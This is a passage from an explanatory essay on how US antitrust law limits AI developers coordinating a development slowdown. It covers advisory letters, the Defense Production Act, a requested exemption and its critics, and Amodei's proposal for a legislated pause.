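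Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. These letters are useful for incident sharing or common tests because a favourable answer makes a government lawsuit unlikely. They don't bind courts, states or customers, so the plaintiffs in *Buist* could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved the alleged agreement.

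Limits ordered by law are the safest. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, the developers would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement. States can also authorise restrictions on competition if they do so clearly and supervise the restrictions closely.

Informal encouragement from officials doesn't make an agreement between rivals lawful. In the 1930s, oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol said the government had known and gone along. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials who "winked at" the scheme couldn't make it legal. Similarly, Trump signed the White House Accord of September 2026, but his signature wouldn't protect the companies if they used their regular meetings to agree on release dates.

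Trump could do more under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Federal officials used it to coordinate medical supplies in the pandemic. Trump would first have to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, which would be awkward because he calls the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX".

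Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That seems right for research and testing, but much less so for limits on the pace of development, which Amodei's second step requires.

### Who wants an exemption?

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Their request goes further than the narrow waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay. Supporters can argue that without an exemption, each company has to choose between racing and losing customers, and that Congress may take too long to write detailed rules.

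Law360's headline indicates that the Trump administration sees the request as large companies trying to protect themselves from newcomers. If OpenAI or Anthropic sought an advisory opinion from Andrew Ferguson's FTC, it would have to describe its plans to an agency already investigating it. Senator Josh Hawley, who wants to make careless developers liable, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

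Critics of concentrated economic power agree with the administration on this. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse", but holds that safety talks can go ahead under a suitable structure. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that Amodei's combination of voluntary cooperation and regulation would create a cartel favouring Anthropic over start-ups and open-source developers.

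The critics' argument is stronger against expensive rules for everyone than against a slowdown by the leaders. If only four large companies paused, smaller competitors would have time to catch up. The leaders could prevent that only by making the limits apply to everyone or by controlling something their competitors need. An exemption could therefore allow a slowdown while still forbidding the companies to fix prices, refuse to supply a competitor or decide who may enter the market. The companies would still be deciding how long their customers had to wait.

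The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a politically mixed group of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, though at least one was open to it, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies to requests for review letters and warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. Another supported binding regulation because the major developers had shown they couldn't be relied on to protect the public.

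One expert also doubted whether agencies could approve a slowdown by weighing lost competition against safety, since *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids that trade-off. If so, agencies can issue guidance on which joint tests and incident reports are acceptable, but they can't make a bare agreement to slow down lawful. Only legislation could do that reliably. The Chamber, which represents businesses, chose the experts, so their answers are informed opinions but don't show what antitrust lawyers in general believe.

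On 30 November Amodei published a second essay that relied much less on voluntary coordination. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a 60-to-90-day pause before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A private agreement on such a limit would face the same antitrust objections as a compute limit, but a statute could impose one.

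Amodei also opposed using the new rules to shield developers from lawsuits. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that companies should remain responsible for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they have complied with AI legislation.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can afford compliance more easily than companies that make many small models. Congress could reduce that problem by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as SB 53 mostly does, though small models can be dangerous too. It had passed no such law by early December. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic could decide this alone without breaking antitrust law.
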